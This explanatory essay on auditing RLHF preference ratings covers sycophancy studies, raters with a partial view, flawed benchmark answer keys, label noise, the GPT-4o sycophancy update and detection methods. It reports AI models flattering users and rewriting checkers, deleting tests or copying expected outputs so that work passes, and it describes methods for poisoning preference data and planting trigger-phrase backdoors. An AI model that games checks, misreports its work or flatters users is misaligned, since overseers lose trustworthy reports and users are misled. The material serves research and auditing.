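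Many answers about values also contain factual claims that an auditor can check. For example, if an answer tells the woman that her father will lose his pension when she stops working, whether that is true doesn't depend on anyone's views about duty.

### Errors that lean one way

The best-documented systematic error is favouring answers that agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful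 answers were also more likely to be chosen.

That result doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by first having an AI grader judge the user's claims. The grader could label a claim valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, so it didn't have to call moral and personal claims true or false. They then counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (ratings by annotators in five countries).

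In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points on valid factual claims, where agreeing is right, and only 3.4 points on invalid claims about morals and relationships. An auditor who flipped every vote for the more agreeable answer would therefore make many correct labels wrong. On the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters leaned the other way by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' instructions and role may explain part of the difference. They also warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their ratings can still learn to favor agreement itself.

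Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what such a lean does to a policy. They count only agreement with a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the belief before training. For a policy that maximises reward minus the usual drift penalty, the change is

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

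Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ grows as developers loosen the penalty, each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over either the agreeing or the correcting answers, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. The same rating error changes how often the model agrees most when the model was undecided. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and agreeing answers score half a point higher than correcting ones. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 62 percent of the time, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time would rise to only 1.6 percent.

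Raters can also favour an answer's style over its content. Casper and colleagues report that models trained on ratings can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can raise their ratings. Length and formatting are harder to classify, because a reader may simply like bullet points or a full explanation. That preference becomes an error when it decides a rating that the rater would want to base on something else, such as whether the recommended dose is safe.

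An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much detail can affect a correction's score. They used the reward model that had helped train Claude 2 to compare answers to users who believed common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. An equally true correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but it still scored lower 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary wrong answers would probably score lower.

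Human raters in the same study mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so their errors more likely came from a lack of expertise than from a wish to be flattered. More time doesn't always prevent such errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, and another in which people missed security flaws that a coding assistant had introduced.

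Expertise doesn't help a rater who can't see what happened, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons, who co-wrote a mathematical paper on raters with a partial view. Emmons explained the two main failures it describes with stories about being told to clean the house as a child. In "deceptive inflation", he sweeps the dirt under the couch, so his parents think the house is cleaner than it is. In "overjustification", he does clean, but keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents will notice, which takes longer and interrupts their television.

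The paper defines deceptive inflation and overjustification by comparison with the policy that is best by the raters' true preferences. Deceptive inflation increases the raters' overestimate of how well things went and makes the result look better to them. Overjustification reduces their underestimate at the expense of the real task. The main theorem is that any policy that is best by the raters' observations but not by their true preferences must do at least one of the two. A model can meet either definition through trial and error, without understanding its raters.

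Overjustification is easy for an auditor to miss because the work gets worse even as the raters' beliefs about it become more accurate. For both failures, the reference judgment has to come from someone who sees more than the rater did. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass, the auditor needs the record of changed files to find the deletion, because even a careful reading of the report won't reveal it.

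### What to check the ratings against

The four usual sources of reference judgments differ in what they cost, what they cover and how they fail.

| Reference judgment | Cost | Coverage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof or software tests | Low per check, high to set up | Mathematics and code that someone can specify exactly | Checks the wrong thing exactly |
| Expert with more time | High per case | Any field that has experts | Misses hard errors, shares the field's habits |
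| Panel | The cost of one judge times its size | Same as its members | Keeps the mistakes that members share |
| AI judge | Low | Nearly anything | Copies biases from its own training or instructions |

Formal proof comes closest to certainty. A program can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that this works only if the problem statement is formalised correctly. In its set of 68 open problems, AI formalised 18 of the statements, and Epoch warns that errors may remain because its staff aren't Lean experts. Checking a proof written in ordinary language avoids the need to formalise the problem but takes much more work, and neither method can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

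AI judges can cover that kind of question cheaply, and some do fairly well. The sycophancy grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 examples. Even a judge that accurate could add errors during an audit, because most of the labels are already right, and so it has many more chances to change a correct label than to fix a wrong one.

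Suppose raters mislabeled 100 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge errs on 8 percent of pairs whether or not the rater was right. The judge will disagree with 92 of the raters' wrong labels and 72 of their correct ones. Changing all 164 labels to match the judge would cut the errors from 100 to 80, but 44 percent of the changes would be wrong. If the judge's mistakes also follow a pattern, the 80 remaining errors could do more harm than the original 100. Even a reference judgment with a low error rate is therefore most useful for choosing which labels to re-examine.

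The judge's instructions can create such a pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on grades from a judge that followed the value's rules, and another copy on grades from a judge that followed rules for the opposite value. In all 20 comparisons, the first copy agreed inappropriately more often, by 2.95 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked these values because judges were likely to reward sycophancy under them, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can happen, but not how common it is.

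Experts and reward models can share biases with the raters they check. The eight models that Yeh and colleagues used were trained on preference data, so they would have classified labels reflecting a bias common to most such data as correct.

### Answer keys that experts had already checked

Two audits in 2026 found serious faults in software tests and mathematical answers, which look like the safest standards available. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts judging each one independently.

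In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4 percent (about 82) of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so working fixes that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

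OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with broken tests are more common in such a group, so 59.4 percent isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of all 500, which is a lower bound because the audit left out the other 362. Starting from failures also makes the audit better at finding tests that reject good solutions than at finding tests that accept bad ones. Similarly, an auditor who rechecks only the answers that raters disliked would miss bad answers that raters liked.

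These flaws also reward the wrong skill. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description hadn't explicitly asked for. The model's reasoning included details of the parameter from the software's later history and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer who only understood the bug would have failed. The model passed because it could predict what the tests would check, and an approval-predictor gains from a rater's mistake in the same way.

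The second case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A program scores each model's answer as right or wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags.

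The revised version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this is a share of the whole benchmark, although some corrections may never have changed a model's score. Few rating audits will involve problems this hard, so the rate may not apply to drug interactions. But anyone using an answer key to overrule raters should first have a sample of it checked independently.

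### Agreement among raters

Auditors often use agreement as a substitute for a reference judgment, because it costs nothing extra when several people have already rated each pair. But agreement measures consistency. If each rater independently picks the right answer with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The agreement formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. Raters who are right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of pairs, and so do raters who are wrong 90 percent of the time, so a misconception that nearly all raters share will produce some of the most consistent labels in the dataset.

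Real raters aren't independent either. Casper and colleagues note that raters who look for text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive or empty answers. Three experts had reviewed each SWE-bench problem, yet a later team found flaws in many of them. To expose a shared mistake, the auditor needs someone whose errors have a different cause. A pharmacist can catch mistakes that lay raters share, though there are some errors that no available expert can detect.

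High agreement can also hide what the raters thought. When Yeh and colleagues let annotators answer "both are bad", the annotators agreed more on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data than on its helpfulness data, apparently because they often agreed that neither answer was acceptable. The original raters didn't have that option, so they had to pick one of two bad answers, and the dataset recorded their choice as a preference.

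Low agreement can come from rater errors or from differences in taste and judgment. If half the raters choose the zoo and half choose shopping, all of them may be right about what they would enjoy. In the groups where raters often disagreed, plain mislabels explained only 2 percent of the unreliable cases, while subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds explained 94 percent.

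## How many errors are enough to matter

Published experiments differ widely on how many errors a dataset can hold before the trained model changes. Some models learned well from data with almost 90 percent wrong labels, while errors in 0.3 percent of the data were enough to manipulate others. Most of this difference comes from whether the errors share a pattern, so an auditor can learn very little from the error rate for the whole dataset.

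### Why classifiers survive so many random errors

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which most labels were wrong. They started with correctly labelled images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) still recognised 91 percent of new digits. On small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

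If each clean label comes with a hundred random labels spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets about ten random labels. The correct digit also gets the clean label, so it leads by about 11 to 10. The random labels push the network toward every digit about equally, so their effects roughly cancel and the correct digit keeps its small lead.

However, the researchers added wrong labels without removing correct ones, and the network needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. A simple one-layer network reached only 40 percent accuracy under the heaviest noise.

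For ratings, the most important condition in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues is that the chance of a wrong label never depended on the image itself. This was true even in the runs that Davis and Wentworth discussed, where particular wrong digits were favoured. A neat seven and a scrawled seven were equally likely to get a wrong label, so the network couldn't use any feature of the drawing to predict an error. When raters favour confident answers, the model can use an answer's confidence to predict their errors.

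Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 1,000 are about drug interactions. Raters choose the wrong answer on 700 of those 1,000 and misclick on 5 percent of the other 99,000 pairs. The dataset then contains 5,650 errors, and the 700 systematic ones affect only 0.7 percent of all pairs. But if a model can recognise questions about drug interactions, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 700 to 300 within a group it can distinguish. Wentworth's condition that the correct label must be the most common one has to hold within every such group, not just across the whole dataset.

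Training also uses ratings differently from digit labels. A classifier only has to pick the top label, so a lead of 11 to 10 works as well as a lead of 11 to 0. A reward model turns the size of the lead into a difference in score. If raters are mostly guessing about the medicine and the right answer wins only 51 of 101 votes, it scores just ln(51/50), or about 0.02 points, higher than the wrong one. Even if the bonus for confident wording described earlier were only a tenth of a point, it would outweigh that difference.

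### A small share of cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* tested how much bad data it takes to spoil a language model. It uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can reach 7 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 5 − 8. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with the program that checks the solution. It can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the checker to always report success. The researchers compared every solution with the original puzzle, so they knew exactly when the model had cheated.

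They trained the models in two stages. For the first, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote about 16,000 solutions for smaller models to imitate. It sometimes cheated, without any prompting, when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers used a common filter that kept every solution that passed the checker, so the cheating solutions, about 1.2 percent of the total, got into the training set. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, with a reward for passing the checker.

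Two of eight small open models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then put the others through the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. These models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. But several began to exploit the checker within 100 training steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96 percent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, that model's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly. The small share of bad examples therefore caused the cheating, at least in this model. But Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated after going through both stages with the cheating examples included, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

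The figure of about 1 percent applies only to the imitation stage. In the second stage, the checker approved every successful cheat, like a rater who falls for the same trick every time. The bad examples showed the model a trick, but rewarding that trick caused most of the damage. Auditors of ratings should worry more about a 1 percent error rate when a later training stage will reward the same mistake.

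In a follow-up experiment, the researchers fixed the imitation set at 2,000 solutions and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them cheats, to separate the effect of the share of cheats from that of dataset size. More cheats led to earlier cheating in all three models they tested. In two of them, cheating also levelled off lower with the 5 percent set, at about 19 and 40 percent, compared with 45 to 52 percent for the higher shares. The third, Llama3.2-3B, reached about 80 percent whatever the share, even though it had stayed below 20 percent after training on the full set. The full set had more cheats (roughly 187, compared with 100 in the 5 percent set), but it also had far more honest solutions.

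This suggests that honest examples can dilute bad ones in small models. *Countdown-Code* contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that a fixed number of poisoned samples was enough regardless of dataset size. It attributes the difference to its much smaller models, which seem to need a higher concentration of bad examples. If that's right, a developer can't protect a large model by adding clean data, and its auditor should report the number of systematic errors as well as the percentage.

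The model cheated in more than one way. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally cheated in 3 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and in 38 percent after both training stages. It mostly copied expected outputs into its code there instead of rewriting the checker. Still, both tricks follow from a rule such as "make the tests pass", which a model can learn without any idea of what the test writer believes.

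### Planted errors in preference data

Security researchers have run experiments closer to an audit of ratings. They plant preference pairs or swap labels to study what an attacker could achieve, so they know exactly which labels are bad.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. They had a language model rewrite good answers to include the mention, then added pairs in which the rewritten answer won. In HH-RLHF, they added 2,000 such pairs to about 44,000. The reward model preferred the planted answers to the raters' favourites 22 percent of the time when trained on the clean data, and 88 percent of the time after the attack.

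The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was 71.8 percent both before and after the planted pairs were added. Testing it only on a random sample of ratings would have shown no change, because the planted pattern was too rare to affect the average. The attack also worked on a larger dataset, where only 1 percent of the pairs were planted. Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward model to choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt and trained the policy on the winners. In most of their experiments, one round of this doubled the frequency of the planted mentions.

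In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) swapped labels in 42,537 Anthropic pairs about harmful requests, then trained three models with direct preference optimization. In one version of the attack, they also added a fixed phrase to the end of each affected prompt to make the model give harmful answers whenever the phrase appeared.

The damage depended heavily on which labels they swapped. They trained a model on the clean data and ranked the pairs by how strongly it had learned to favour the right answer. Swapping the labels of the top-ranked pairs did far more damage than swapping labels at random. When they swapped the top 0.5 percent (about 212 pairs), GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers at 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the longest training run. Random swaps had to cover 4 percent of the data to reach the same rating.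 So a wrong label seems to do the most harm on a question whose answer would otherwise be clear. Lay raters presumably make many of their mistakes on close calls, which would make those mistakes less harmful than an attacker's. The dangerous exceptions are questions that are clear to a pharmacist but that most lay raters get wrong.

Without the added phrase, the attack needed far more bad labels. Swapping a carefully chosen 25 percent had about the same effect as swapping a random 50 percent. This difference fits the drug-interaction example above. The researchers had swapped only half a percent of the dataset, but that included every pair containing the phrase, so the error rate was 100 percent among the pairs a model could identify by the phrase.

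Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that spreading the swapped pairs across more topics didn't make the attack stronger. The most damaging pairs differed from model to model, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two models, so a list of high-risk labels made for one model may be of little use to someone auditing another.

These percentages shouldn't serve as thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier attacks that manipulated a model by swapping as little as 0.3 percent of labels. By contrast, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) calls training on human feedback "surprisingly robust" to attacks that mislabel harmful answers when a trigger is present. That study even favored the attacker by assuming that developers reuse the same prompts in both training stages and never check for hostile labels. Direct preference optimization may also be more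 fragile than methods with a separate reward model, for which Pathmanathan and colleagues give a minimum of about 4 percent.

| Experiment | Bad data | Behaviour that increased |
|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | About 1.2% cheating solutions, followed by a reward that approves cheats | Cheating on programming tests |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% to 5% planted pairs | Mentions of a chosen company or group |
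| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% to 5% swapped labels with a fixed phrase | Harmful answers after the phrase |

All of these experiments measured a narrow bad habit rather than approval-seeking. A model can learn to praise Coca-Cola and may still have learned nothing about raters. To detect a model that predicts raters' approval, researchers would have to plant one kind of rater error and then test whether the model also exploits another kind that the data never contained. For instance, they could plant votes for confident wrong answers about medicines and test whether the model also starts to flatter users about their poems. The belief-changing experiments on o3 did test for deference to a grader, but they didn't vary the number of errors.

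The mix of errors may matter too, although the earlier 24-error calculation counts every error equally. Two hundred errors of many kinds, with nothing in common except what raters believe, would be much stronger evidence for a model of raters than two hundred errors that share one phrase, which a simple rule about that phrase could explain. Variety could therefore matter more than number for approval-seeking. The topic-spreading result doesn't settle this, because all the errors in that attack still shared the fixed phrase.

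### How optimisation enlarges an error

The policy can make a mistake far more often than the raters' data would suggest. The usual drift penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training finds the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty, the probability of each answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

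where $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential comes from a balance between reward and penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y))$ to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the formula.

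Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are flattering and wrong, the reward model scores them 1 point higher than the rest, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Each flattering answer gets a relative boost of $e^{1/0.25} = e^4$, or about 54.6. The new share is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 54.6}{0.02 \times 54.6 + 0.98} \approx 0.53$$

So a behaviour that appeared in one answer out of 50 now appears in more than half. The result depends only on the overrating divided by $\beta$:

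| Penalty $\beta$ | Overrated by 0.5 points | Overrated by 1 point | Overrated by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 13% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 53% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Raters don't have to be extreme to produce an overrating of 1 point, which in the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to 73 out of 100 raters preferring the flattering answer. The lay raters in the statin example produced a gap of 0.85 points, which would raise a behaviour from 2 percent to about 38 percent at the same $\beta$. If only 55 out of 100 raters preferred the wrong answer, the behaviour would rise from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

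This calculation depends on how far the reward model overrates a type of answer, how often the original model gives it, and how strong the penalty is. It does not use the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. A thousand wrong labels on a rare type of question can produce the full 1-point gap if they are most of the labels for that type. An auditor who wants to rank errors by importance therefore needs all three numbers for each kind of error.

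Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without further training. If 2 percent of answers are flattering and those always score highest, the chance of picking a flattering answer from 32 is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48 percent.

The formula describes a fully optimized policy. Real training often stops earlier, and a network can't adjust the probability of every answer separately. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their attack became more effective as they lowered $\beta$, which matches the direction of the formula.

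### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues used the same formula to work out that training on ratings makes sycophancy worse when agreeing answers have a higher average of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. (Here $\beta$ is the penalty strength. They use it for the inverse, so their 4 is 0.25 here.) When the penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing average rewards, and agreement with a false belief grows if agreeing answers score higher on average.

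With a weaker penalty, average scores can be a poor guide to the effect of training, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1 point, while among the agreeing answers, 99 out of 100 score 0 and one unusually charming answer scores 5. Correcting answers then average 1 point and agreeing answers 0.05, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. If the model agreed 10 percent of the time before training, agreement does fall slightly at $\beta = 1$, to about 9 percent. At $\beta = 0.5$, however, it rises to 77 percent, nearly all of it from the charming answer.

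They also traced the reward gap back to the raters. For each question, they paired every agreeing answer with every correcting one and converted the share of raters who preferred the agreeing answer into log-odds. If the average log-odds is above zero, an ideal reward model will favour agreement. Agreement can win most of the votes without the average being positive. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 2 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is grotesque. Agreement wins about 54 percent of all votes, yet the average log-odds is slightly below zero. The argument assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If the preferences don't fit, the reward can favour correction even when the average is positive.

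Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was well over ten times the size of the smallest.

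Next they sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from a different language model. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it where correction had. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, since the score gaps measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

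The 30 to 40 percent figure is less reliable. The researchers used different instructions to get the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward models may have scored the agreeing ones higher partly for their warmer style. The researchers acknowledge this but didn't control for length or tone. In one of their example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly an error.

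Their proposed correction leaves the labels alone and changes the reward. Whenever a user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every answer that agrees with it:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

Each $m$ is again the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over that kind of answer. In the example with flattering answers at 2 percent, the ratio is $e^4$ and $\lambda$ is exactly the 1 point of overrating, so the share stays at 2 percent. The paper proves that this policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the original model did. The correction doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was originally.

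They tested the amplification mechanism on real reward models but presented the correction only as a theorem. Using it would require a detector that can identify when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy when picking the best of several answers. It is still unknown whether the minimal correction would preserve more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

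### When every label is right

The earlier experiment showed that a reward model can overrate an answer even when every label is correct. One reason is that many scoring rules can fit the same labels equally well but give different scores to answers unlike the ones raters saw.

Suppose pharmacists label 10,000 pairs of answers about medicines perfectly. The model that wrote the answers cited official guidelines only when it could reproduce them accurately, so the answer with a citation was nearly always the correct one. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to reward citing a guideline. The policy can then raise its score by inventing guidelines. Rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because they are all correct and none of the pairs contains an invented guideline.

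Strong optimisation can make even a very rare answer common. If the original model invented a guideline in one of every 10,000 answers and the reward model overrated such answers by 5 points, the formula puts their share after optimisation at about 1.5 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 69 percent at $\beta = 0.5$. Something similar seems to have happened in the 2020 summary experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, where the most heavily optimised summaries included triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The reward model had probably never learned to score these low, since it's hard to believe that raters liked them.

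Developers can address this problem by collecting ratings of the policy's current answers during training and updating the reward model whenever the policy finds a new way to score well. This should work for invented guidelines, which a pharmacist can catch after a few appear. It works less well for a system that can plan and act in the world, because the system might find a high-scoring plan by reasoning alone, and people may not see the plan until the system carries it out.

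To tell the two problems apart, an auditor can compare two samples. Frequent errors in the original labels point to the raters. If the original labels hold up but the trained policy's highest-scoring answers turn out to be bad, the reward model has probably extrapolated badly. (A mistake that the auditor shares with the raters would pass both checks.)

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

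OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

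The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI published no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

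The formula shows how changing the weights could have such an effect without adding any wrong labels to the data. In an invented example, the main signal scores flattering answers half a point below honest ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 1 point above. With 90 percent of the weight on the main signal, flattering answers are 0.35 points behind overall. At $\beta = 0.25$, training reduces their share from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. With equal weights, they are 0.25 points ahead, and their share rises to about 5 percent. An auditor who examined each signal separately would have missed the change, because it came from the weights.

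Unlike a hired annotator, the person who gives a thumbs up or down usually wrote the question and may well hold the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from users who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent labellers, since people tend to favour answers that match their own views. They haven't tested this. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because many things changed at once.

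OpenAI's tests before release failed as one would expect from the comparison of goodness-trackers and approval-predictors. The company tried the update on a small group of users and measured their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users liked it, but the same kind of feedback had helped to train the model. The other standard evaluations also looked fine, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

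## Finding errors in a large dataset

OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the statistics that developers watch while training a reward model don't reliably expose bad labels either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes training reward models on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. Halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers took swapping about 16 percent of the labels for a small model and about 33 percent for a larger one. With half the labels swapped, the data no longer indicated which answer was better, but the scores still weren't random, as longer answers tended to score higher.

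Auditors therefore have to re-examine the labels. Nobody can carefully re-read a million pairs, so much of the work is choosing which ones to read.

### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

A random sample should come first, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

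$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If auditors check 3,000 pairs and find no errors, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. A dataset of a million pairs could still contain up to about 1,000 errors, and all of them could concern drug interactions.

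The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80 percent, the bound rises to 0.125 percent.

An overall sample says very little about small topics. If 1,000 of the million pairs concern drug interactions, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them, and there is a 5 percent chance that it will contain none. For the same amount of work, auditors could divide the data into 50 topics and check 60 pairs in each. A topic with no errors in 60 checks probably has an error rate below 5 percent. That is a much weaker bound than 0.1 percent, but it would expose a topic on which most of the labels are wrong. (Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of failing, so two or three of the 50 could be wrong.)

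Most real samples will contain errors. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 100 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The checkers judged 13 labels wrong and 69 correct, and called the other 18 pairs ties. This result is compatible with a true error rate of about 8 to 21 percent.

Other estimates for the same dataset are much higher. Yeh and colleagues compared the labels with their eight reward models and found that, on 26 percent of the pairs, fewer than half of the models agreed with the label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels are noisy. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and much of the gap probably comes from how each method treats ties and matters of taste.

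### Ranking pairs by suspicion

After estimating the number of errors from the sample, the auditors need to find them. A detector assigns each pair a suspicion score, and people check the pairs with the highest scores. As with the AI judge described earlier, many of the flagged labels will be correct. Suppose 1 percent of a million labels are wrong, and a detector flags 70 percent of the wrong labels and 20 percent of the correct ones. It flags 7,000 wrong labels and 198,000 correct ones. Even so, a flagged pair is about three times as likely to be mislabeled as a random one.

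#### A committee of reward models

Yeh and colleagues built their detector from the same eight reward models, counting how many scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The models often disagreed with one another, so a detector based on any single model would have produced a rather different list.

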